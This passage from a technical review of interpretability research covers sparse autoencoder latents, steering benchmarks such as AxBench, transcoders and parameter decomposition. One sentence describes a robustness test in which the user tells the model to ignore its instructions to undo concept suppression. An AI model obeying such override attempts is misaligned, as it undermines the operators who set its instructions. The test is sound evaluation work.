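| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

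The weighted SAE code beat the raw activations on all 12 tasks. The margins were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the code scored slightly lower on one measure for computer programs. An embedding model trained specifically for retrieval did better on several tasks, mainly in mathematics, though its training data may have included the matching theorems.

Without the weighting, the SAE usually did worse than the raw activations because a handful of its latents fire on almost every token. One of them, described as "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens in general text and was among the five largest contributors to nearly every unweighted match. Smith and colleagues had also found that SAEs tend to contain very frequent latents that are hard to interpret. With the weighting, rarer latents determine the match. For example, the English counterpart of a Chinese term for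 "fee" ranked 13th with raw activations and 40th with the unweighted code. It ranked first with the weighted code, mostly because of a latent for fees and payments.

The random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every task, so the gain depends on what the SAE learned, not just on having a wide, sparse code in which common entries count for less. Random dictionaries look much better in sparse probing, where labels help to choose the latents and set their weights. Matching has no labels to compensate for latents that mean little, so the random control is more informative there.

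The comparison with the control shows that the SAE's learned firing patterns track shared meaning better than random ones do. This does not establish that the SAE fully recovers the network's directions, because the method, like sparse probing, uses only the encoder and does not test the decoder's directions.

Like the earlier random controls, this one does not settle the superposition claim. Yang and colleagues varied the dictionary width. In matching Lean theorems to those in a third proof checker, HOL Light, the score rose from 0.817 with about 16,000 latents to 0.935 with a million, while for Metamath it leveled off at about 65,000 latents. But even the smallest dictionary has over four times as many latents as Gemma-2-9B has dimensions. A comparison with ICA, or with an SAE that has fewer latents than dimensions, would show whether the task needs an overcomplete dictionary.

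## Steering a model's output

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, so it tests whether a direction affects what the model does, whereas classifying and matching texts only require reading the activations. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought up the bridge in its answers. SAEs did badly when other researchers compared this kind of steering with simpler methods, but later work found that the result depends heavily on the choice of latents.

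### Where a steering direction comes from

The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector to the activation at every token in one layer:

x → x + αw.

Here w is the direction and α is the strength. A small α may change nothing, and a large one makes the model repeat itself.

With an SAE, the steering vector w is the decoder direction dₖ of a chosen latent. Instead of adding αdₖ to the activation x, some researchers clamp the latent. They change its value from zₖ to α, decode, and add back the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The other latents' contributions cancel out, leaving x + (α − zₖ)dₖ. This is the same as adding αdₖ when the latent was off (zₖ = 0).

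Difference-in-means, the labeled baseline in the semi-NMF experiments, sets w to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested a version built from individual activation differences and found it more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. Variation in their directions explained the failures better than variation in their sizes.

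Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the model's weights. If part of the network computes Wx, the simplest LoRA update turns this into

Wx + α(a · x)b.

The update always adds the direction b, in an amount that depends on the input. Gradient descent trains a and b on responses that contain the concept. A higher-rank update adds several such terms.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. It took 500 concepts per layer from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

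The detection test measured how well each method separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Difference-in-means and linear probes both had an average AUC of about 0.94, compared with 0.70 for the SAE latents.

For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ten everyday instructions. As in the semi-NMF experiments, the score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings from 0 to 2. The ratings here are for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the final score.

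For example, in a later experiment, a model with an amplified latent for alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

The table shows average steering scores for Gemma-2-9B. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 are trained edits to the activations, and ReFT-r1 uses a single direction.

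| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.186 | 0.143 |

For each concept, the last row uses the latent that best separated the labeled training texts, instead of the one whose description supplied the concept. This change raised the SAE's detection score from 0.70 to about 0.92 but did not improve steering. The gain in detection came evidently because many of the original latents did not match their descriptions well.

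Probes show the same gap between reading and writing. They were among the best detectors, but their steering scores averaged only about 0.10, below the SAE's. One reason is that a good probe has to ignore other features. Suppose a feature lies along f = (1, 0) and a second one along g = (0.8, 0.6). A probe for the first that ignores the second must be perpendicular to g, for example w = (0.6, −0.8). This vector equals

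(5/3)f − (4/3)g,

so adding it strengthens the first feature but also strongly suppresses the second. An SAE has separate encoder and decoder directions, so it avoids this particular problem.

A single direction can steer a model much better than the SAE does. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for each concept to make responses with the concept more likely than ordinary ones. On the same Gemma-2-9B concepts, these vectors scored 0.892 at layer 20 and 0.624 at layer 31. The SAE's low scores therefore can't be due only to its use of a single direction.

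Prompting still performed best, though chat models are trained to respond to prompts. It works less well when the aim is to keep a concept out of the answers and the user tells the model to ignore its instructions. In that test on Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored at most 0.561, while the best trained vector scored 0.952.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain why a latent that detects a concept may not steer toward it. One of their latents fires on the word "primary". When they amplified it after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, because later layers used the latent as a sign that the previous word was "primary" and predicted what usually follows it. Another latent promoted the word "hair", and when they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

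To find latents of the second kind, the researchers compute an output score:

1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, after normalization, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Strongly amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,".
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, with a small adjustment for its rank.

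This takes one run of the model per latent and no labeled examples. Most latents in early layers reflected the input, while high output scores appeared mainly in later layers. Few latents scored high on both measures.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter to 90 SAEs of their own. Both studies used AxBench's scoring.

| Study and model | All latents | Latents with high output scores |
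|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| Arad and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.387 | 0.470 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but only part of it came from filtering the latents. At layer 31, their unfiltered latents scored 0.387, while the same kind of latents had scored 0.140 in AxBench. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this gap. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

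The filter also changes which concepts are tested, because each AxBench concept has one latent and discarding the latent discards the concept. The filtered SAE score covers only the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA and the other baselines cover all 500. Concepts with a strong effect on particular words may be easier to steer with every method.

Wang, Hu and colleagues obtained still higher scores, from 0.289 to 0.399, by choosing latents that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. For each SAE, they kept the group of latents that steered best, which may inflate the gain. They also found that more interpretable SAEs were only slightly better at steering. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score.

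According to the abstract, this relationship disappears after selection. But the calculation behind that claim compares interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the final steering score. An interpretable SAE that starts with a good score may have less room to improve, so the result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best latents.

Even a good ranking may miss useful latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Steering with other latents whose directions were close to a probe's worked about as well, as we would expect if the SAE had split a concept among several latents.

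### The 2026 rebuttal

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. It used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball". The SAEs came from layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B and had about 131,000 latents, with only 10 or 11 active per token.

The researchers first measured the share of tokens in each post on which a latent fired. They counted the latent as "on" when this share exceeded a threshold, and checked how well that predicted each tag. The score was a calibrated version of F1,

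2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The factor c adjusts for how common the tag is. With the researchers' settings, it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so firing on an unrelated post costs ten times as much as missing a relevant one.

They then removed latents with very low output scores and tags with fewer than 50 posts, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum. They tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, which left layer 17 and the other four forums as a check. For each pair, they clamped the latent at 20 strengths and tested the model on 20 instructions.

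On several forums, the chosen latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had scored around 0.6. They scored far higher than SAEs and difference-in-means had on AxBench, but lower than prompting. The title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is therefore true only of some baselines.

Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to follow than many automatic descriptions. Easier labels alone do not explain the SAE's improvement, because both methods used the same labels and the gap between steering and prompting still mostly closed on the rating for including the concept.

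#### Do the latents cause what their labels describe?

Amplifying a latent is a causal test of its label, since a latent might fire on baseball posts without making the model write about baseball. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output-score filter, the only part of the selection that measures a latent's effect, steering got only modestly worse. Most of the chosen latents therefore promoted the topic they had been matched with, even when they were matched by firing patterns alone.

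This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by their firing did not help. The selection criterion may explain the difference. The lowest threshold requires a latent to fire on more than 5% of the tokens in a post, which favors latents that track a topic throughout a text over those that respond to one word. The "primary" latent would probably not meet this threshold.

Selecting latents helps steering even without new labels. The researchers tested this by giving the selected latents their original descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE latents. These latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones with Neuronpedia descriptions.

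The success did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with public SAEs. The judge also made mistakes. When a latent for ornithology was amplified, Gemma described Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer a zero on whether it included the concept.

#### The reply from AxBench

Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, responded in June 2026 with *Methodological disaster zone*, a song with extensive notes. The second verse is about the weaknesses of the causal methods his own group prefers. In the notes, Potts restates AxBench's main argument that SAEs are not competitive at this kind of steering and that no internal method beats prompting at the basic task. He also argues that supposedly unsupervised SAE research tends to end up using supervision. The reply contains no new steering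 experiment.

### The dictionary or the choice of latents?

How SAE latents are selected and labeled explains a large part of AxBench's result. Filtering latents by output score nearly doubled the SAE's score in four of the five cases in the table, and the Stack Exchange procedure brought results for the best forums up to LoRA's level. Selection and labeling could also explain why semi-NMF parts steered better than randomly chosen SAE latents in the earlier experiment.

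But the dictionary also limits what selection can achieve. Suppose a tenth of the latents steer with a score of 0.6 and the rest with a score of 0.1. The average is 0.15, close to AxBench's result, and a perfect filter would raise it to 0.6. Users get 0.6 if they can restrict themselves to concepts with a good latent, but something closer to 0.15 if they start with an arbitrary concept and take the latent with the matching description.

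Jørgensen and Hansen's selection has this restriction because it keeps only the 50 best matches per forum. It shows that the dictionary contains good steering directions for some topics, but not how often a user would find one for a topic chosen in advance.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's published scores for AxBench's concepts and did not train it on the Stack Exchange tags. LoRA might have improved with clearer labels, as prompting did. The SAE procedure could also use thousands of tagged posts, whereas AxBench's supervised methods had 144 examples per concept.

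A comparison can fairly let SAEs use labels if the other methods get the same labels, concepts and tuning. Once labels are available, though, SAEs lose their main advantage over difference-in-means and trained vectors. Their remaining advantage is that one dictionary serves many concepts. Potts estimates that the training compute for the Gemma Scope collection would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and argues that training thousands of small supervised models can be cheaper.

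The supervised result is more useful for the recovery claim, because labels were used only to choose the latents and did not shape their directions. Searching a large dictionary would also not find a good direction by luck, since the closest of 131,000 random directions in about 3,500 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with any given target. Running the same selection on a random dictionary, neurons and independent components would show how much of the success is specific to SAEs.

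### Why steering says little about superposition

Even a direction that steers well need not be one the model uses. To a first approximation, adding w changes the output by Jw, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If Ju = 0 for some other vector u, then

J(w + u) = Jw,

so w and w + u have the same effect. If u is as long as w and perpendicular to it, the two steering vectors are 45 degrees apart.

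*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across two models and five traits, changing a steering vector in a perpendicular direction or extracting it by a different method produced equivalent behavior. The vectors reliably steered the models, but their success did not show which direction represented the trait. The link between the experiments and the mathematical argument is not fully proven, and the tests covered only middle layers.

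Steering can also push activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as "controlled damage" to the model. A strong push may trigger a behavior through a mechanism that no normal input would activate. The direction then affects the behavior but does not explain how the model usually produces it.

Counting the directions that successfully steer a model does not show whether it uses superposition, and neither does counting the concepts that probes can read. If a model has perpendicular features for formal language and for law, adding both might make a text read like a contract. The two features and their sum would then be three useful steering directions without superposition. AxBench's 500 concepts per layer are also far fewer than the dimensions of either model.

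Poor steering is equally weak evidence against superposition, because the SAE may have missed the feature or the researcher may have picked the wrong latent. The trained vectors can steer the model on a concept when the SAE latent for it cannot, but because they are trained to change the output, they don't reveal how many separate features the network stores.

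## Transcoders

Steering shows what happens when a researcher adds a direction to the activations, but not how the model normally computes with it. Transcoders are meant to capture that computation. They are sparse dictionaries like SAEs, but they are trained to reproduce the output of an MLP, the block of neurons in each layer, from its input. They score higher than SAEs on several tests. However, many of their most active latents are close copies of single neurons, which researchers can read directly from the network's weights.

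### Describing an output and imitating the MLP

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP and y the vector that comes out. An SAE trained on the MLP's output minimizes

‖y − W_dec ReLU(W_enc y + b_enc) − b_dec‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

while a transcoder minimizes

‖y − W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) − b_dec‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The only difference is that the SAE's encoder takes the MLP's output y, while the transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input x. The SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, so it only needs to find a sparse code for it. The transcoder has to compute y from x, as the MLP does, so its encoder directions describe the MLP's inputs and its decoder directions describe the MLP's outputs.

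Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to evaluate transcoders in detail. Their main interest was in tracing connections between layers. Latent i in one layer directly contributes

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to latent j in a later layer, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of the first latent and eⱼ the encoder direction of the second. The strength zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights. Researchers can therefore list what tends to activate a latent without running the model. In GPT-2 small, for example, the tokens with the strongest direct effect on one latent included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames. Between two SAE latents, the influence has to pass through the MLP's neurons, whose response changes with the input, so a connection measured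 on one text may not hold on another.

Transcoders have two common variants. A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to the output, so that a single matrix handles the linear part of the MLP's computation. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses this second kind.

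A transcoder learns new weights, whereas parameter decomposition splits the network's own, so a transcoder can produce the right outputs by different steps from the network's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, demonstrates this with an MLP that computes the absolute value of each input number separately. The input (1, 1, 1) is very common in the training data. Three latents that copy the relevant neurons have a total sparsity penalty of 3λ on this input, where λ is the penalty coefficient. A single latent that recognizes the whole input can produce the same output by activating at √3 and writing along the unit vector (1, 1, 1)/√3, with a penalty of about 1.73λ. Training can therefore favor memorizing this input over copying the MLP's method.

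Cross-layer transcoders have more room for such shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that, in a small logical network with a known circuit, these transcoders can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. If the network uses A to compute B and then B to compute C, a latent for A can write C directly, which gives the correct output but leaves B out of the explanation.

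### Higher interpretability scores

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and skip transcoders to reproduce the MLP outputs of four models, using eight billion tokens for each. Llama 3.1 70B described about 500 latents per dictionary, then tested the descriptions by fuzzing (judging whether marked tokens activate the latent) and by detection (picking out the passages that activate it). The table gives the results with 32 active latents per token. Added loss is the percentage by which the model's prediction loss rises when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's.

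| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Added loss, SAE | Added loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

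The skip transcoder did better on every measure. Its descriptions also held up better on weak activations.

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues also trained transcoders without the skip connection. These scored 85.4% on fuzzing, almost as high as the skip version, but their added loss was 1.23%, slightly worse than the SAE's. With 64 active latents, the added loss was 1.46%, nearly twice the SAE's 0.79%. A plain transcoder is easier to interpret than an SAE but reconstructs less accurately, while a transcoder with the skip connection reconstructs more accurately than the SAE. But the skip connection's matrix, W_skip, is dense, acts on every token and does not count toward L0. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a component nobody has interpreted, and Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

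On sparse probing, the skip transcoder scored higher than the SAE in five of the six layers tested in Pythia-160M, but lower in all three layers of Gemma 2 2B for which both scores are available.

The interpretability advantage may also depend on the encoder's input. Paulo and colleagues' SAEs took the MLP's output, whereas the transcoders took its input. Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE that also took the MLP's input. They examined 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The transcoder's latents did seem less superficial, since only 6 of the 41 responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the 38 for the SAE. Repeating the larger study with SAEs on MLP inputs would show how much of the advantage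 comes from imitating the MLP's computation.

### A language model with known neurons

Interpretability scores do not show whether a latent matches anything in the network. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore built a language model in which the units to be recovered are known. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and they trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP computes

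y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

with 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight strongest stay active on each token. Each neuron has a key, the row of V_in that determines when it fires, and a value, the column of V_out that it writes. Every output is thus a sum of at most eight vectors from a known list, weighted by non-negative strengths, exactly as an SAE assumes.

The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. They scored 0.866 in an automated test where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605. Those in an equally wide model without the limit on active neurons scored only 0.667, so sparsity seems to matter more than width for interpretability.

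The researchers trained SAEs and transcoders with 8,192 latents each on the MLP of the third layer. For every true value vector, they found the most similar decoder direction, then averaged the cosine similarities. The table also gives the reconstruction error relative to the variation in the outputs. Each result is an average over three seeds, and the similarities varied by about 0.0002 between seeds.

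| Sparsity setting | Error, SAE | Error, transcoder | Similarity, SAE | Similarity, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE in every setting, but its recovery was only partial. Its similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.464 to 62 degrees. The closest of 8,192 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.23, so both methods did much better than chance.

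#### Why the SAE missed the answer

The SAE's decoder had room for exactly the right 8,192 vectors, and its input was the output it had to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its failure to the weaker constraint. In their view, an SAE can learn directions that help reconstruction but have no role in the MLP, while a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's responses across its whole range of inputs.

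Another possible explanation is that the transcoder's encoder has an easier task. It can copy the keys the MLP uses to select neurons, whereas the SAE's encoder has to infer from the sum y which neurons were active. If the value vectors point in random directions, seven neurons are active at strength 1, and an eighth is active at strength ½, then around 12 of the inactive neurons will have a projection above ½ by chance, by the same calculation as for the artificial activations with 3,200 directions. An encoder that projects y onto the true value vectors would therefore find the seven strong neurons but usually miss the weak one. So a simple encoder may fail to identify the active neurons even if the decoder can represent them correctly.

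Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder also outperformed the SAE when its sparsity rule differed from the MLP's and it could no longer copy the MLP exactly. A perfect architectural match therefore can't be the only reason for its advantage. But the transcoder still received the same input as the MLP's neurons in every setting, so the encoder could explain part of the gap. Training only the SAE's encoder, with its decoder fixed at the true value vectors, would show how large that part is.

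#### Compressing the known neurons

In a second experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. About 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts and expressions of time. Compressing a wide sparse network can therefore produce the polysemantic neurons that the superposition hypothesis predicts. The experiment does not show that ordinary networks are compressed versions of wider ones, because here the researchers started with the wide network.

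### Latents that copy neurons

A transcoder succeeds in the sparse transformer if it finds the neurons, but researchers already have the neurons in an ordinary network, so finding them again adds little. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how often 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models rediscover neurons.

They first had to give each neuron an encoder direction. In these models a neuron's value is

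aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ,

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the projections of x onto two learned directions, called gate and up, and σ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. When gᵢ is large, σ(gᵢ) is close to gᵢ, so

aᵢ ≈ gᵢuᵢ = ¼[(uᵢ + gᵢ)² − (uᵢ − gᵢ)²].

A large positive value therefore requires an input aligned with the sum of the two directions, and a large negative value requires one aligned with their difference. This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have high cosine similarity to those of a single neuron.

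The table shows two of their measurements. The first covers a single layer two thirds of the way through the model and uses a similarity threshold of 0.6. The second averages over the second half of the layers and uses a threshold of 0.7. "Activity" is the share of all latent activations that come from neuron features.

| Model | Latents, one layer | Activity, one layer | Latents, later half | Activity, later half |
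|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 9.4% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire much more often than other latents. By the stricter measure, neuron features account for more than half of the activity in seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share is 14%, in Qwen 3 1.7B. Chance cannot explain the matches, because a random direction in Gemma 3 4B would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08 with its closest neuron.

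The latents also tend to fire when their neurons do. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, the neuron's value predicted, with a median AUC of 0.977, whether the matching latent was active. The latent is usually more selective, though. In one layer, it fired about a third as often as the neuron.

MLP-output SAEs also contain neuron features. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 4.4% of SAE latents matched a neuron's output direction with a similarity above 0.5, and these latents accounted for 19% of the activity.

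#### Replacing the MLP with its strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether neurons could replace transcoders. They kept the strongest 32, 64 or 128 signed units on each token, multiplied them by the MLP's own output weights, and passed the result through a trained linear map. The model's next-token predictions changed less with these sparsified MLPs than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

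The setup of this comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to preserve the model's predictions but evaluated the public transcoders without such an adjustment. The transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 did better than the sparsified MLPs at tracing a prediction back through the network with 10 to 100 active units per token.

#### What the other latents do

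The transcoder would still be valuable if its remaining latents captured real structure that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt this for three reasons.

A Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. Even if the other latents reproduce the right output values, they do not reproduce how the output responds to changes in the input.

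Retraining with a different random seed also changed most of the other latents. A TopK transcoder with a million latents shared only about 22,000 with a second run, roughly the number of signed neurons in that layer (20,480). About half of the shared latents were neuron features.

However, Shabalin and Piotrowski's general conclusion that only neuron features are stable does not hold for transcoders trained with a JumpReLU. Of about 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred across seeds but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable latents did not match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these latents.

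Their third argument is that other latents "barely move" from their random starting directions in TopK transcoders. The median similarity between the trained and starting encoder directions was 0.48. But, as with the soft-frozen SAEs, a latent with that similarity can still have learned a great deal, since the component of its trained direction perpendicular to its starting direction has length √(1 − 0.48²), or about 0.88.

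The starting point affects which solution training finds. Initializing the encoders at neuron directions raised the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Transcoders that reconstruct equally well can therefore differ in how much their latents look like neurons.

Two case studies suggest that the other latents sometimes matter. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers selected 87 latents that write to the part of the MLP output used for the task. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 23.6% left after removing the 28 neurons known to perform the task. Removing only the 63 latents that closely matched those neurons lowered it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artifacts of training. But accuracy fell much further when all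 87 were removed than when only the 63 were, which suggests that the 24 contribute in combination with the rest.

The second case is the concept "red" in Gemma 3 4B. The neurons active on the Russian word for "red" were polysemantic. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". One latent's decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The transcoder may have found a feature that the MLP spreads over several neurons, though the researchers remain unsure whether the model itself represents it.

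These results suggest that transcoders have a smaller advantage than their interpretability scores indicate, because much of their activity in later layers comes from units that researchers could have obtained without training a dictionary. The strongest case for transcoders is now that they isolate narrow concepts, such as "red" and two-word phrases, which single neurons do not.

### Transcoders and the superposition claim

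Transcoders and SAEs often produce similar latents. This agreement is not independent evidence for superposition, because both methods assume sparse, overcomplete directions.

A transcoder can also return latents when the MLP has no features to find. Suppose the MLP only rotates its input, so that y = Rx. Choose any n perpendicular unit directions e₁, …, eₙ. Since

eᵢ · x = ReLU(eᵢ · x) − ReLU(−eᵢ · x),

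a transcoder with 2n latents can reproduce the rotation exactly. It then has twice as many latents as dimensions, and the choice of directions is arbitrary. A skip transcoder is a useful control here, because W_skip can take over the whole rotation and leave the latents with nothing to do.

The sparse transformer does not test the claim either, because its designers gave each MLP 8,192 neurons that write into 256 dimensions. In ordinary models, latents that copy neurons provide no evidence of superposition beyond the number of neurons, which is not enough alone to establish it.

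The 54,000 stable latents that match no neuron are more interesting, because they outnumber both the layer's 2,560 dimensions and its 10,240 neurons. But the two runs used the same text and training objective, so frequent patterns in the text could lead both to the same latents. As with the neurons, the test is whether later layers use these directions separately.

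## Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weight matrices into simple parts, whereas a transcoder learns new weights. It looks for a split in which each input needs only a few parts. This allows a more direct test of superposition, because a matrix can have more separately used parts than its rank only if their directions overlap. In a small language model, the matrices for which counts are available have fewer parts than their rank, but the method may undercount.

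### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

The method writes a weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which turns an activation x into (v · x)u. It measures x along the direction v and scales u by the result. Δ is what the C parts leave out. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one parts that reproduce it exactly, and it cannot exceed the number of rows or columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, needs no more parts than the rank, but parameter decomposition may use more.

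Current versions train a second network that takes the activations as input and gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. A part has to stay if its g is 1, while parts with a g of 0 can be removed, kept or scaled to anything in between, in any combination, and the model's output should stay the same. To test this, the researchers multiply every part by some number between its g and 1, run the model with the altered matrices, and measure how far its predictions have moved. They use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Training reduces both this divergence and the number of important parts.

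Parts in superposition can pass this test. The three features f₁, f₂ and f₃ from the earlier example lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, so a matrix with these directions as its rows has rank two. If this matrix feeds into a ReLU and only f₁ is on, the ReLU sets the second and third outputs to zero, so removing either of those rows, wholly or partly, leaves the final result unchanged. The network therefore uses three parts of this matrix separately, one more than its rank. Two parts could also reproduce the matrix, but some features would then need both.

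### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part was as large as the whole network, and APD used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on each input. Later in 2025, three of the same researchers published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which uses rank-one parts, trains a network to predict their importance, and tests those predictions by giving the parts random strengths. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that random strengths were not enough for language models, because an optimizer could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that made the output worse than random. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for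 damaging combinations during training. It also penalizes parts that are important too often.

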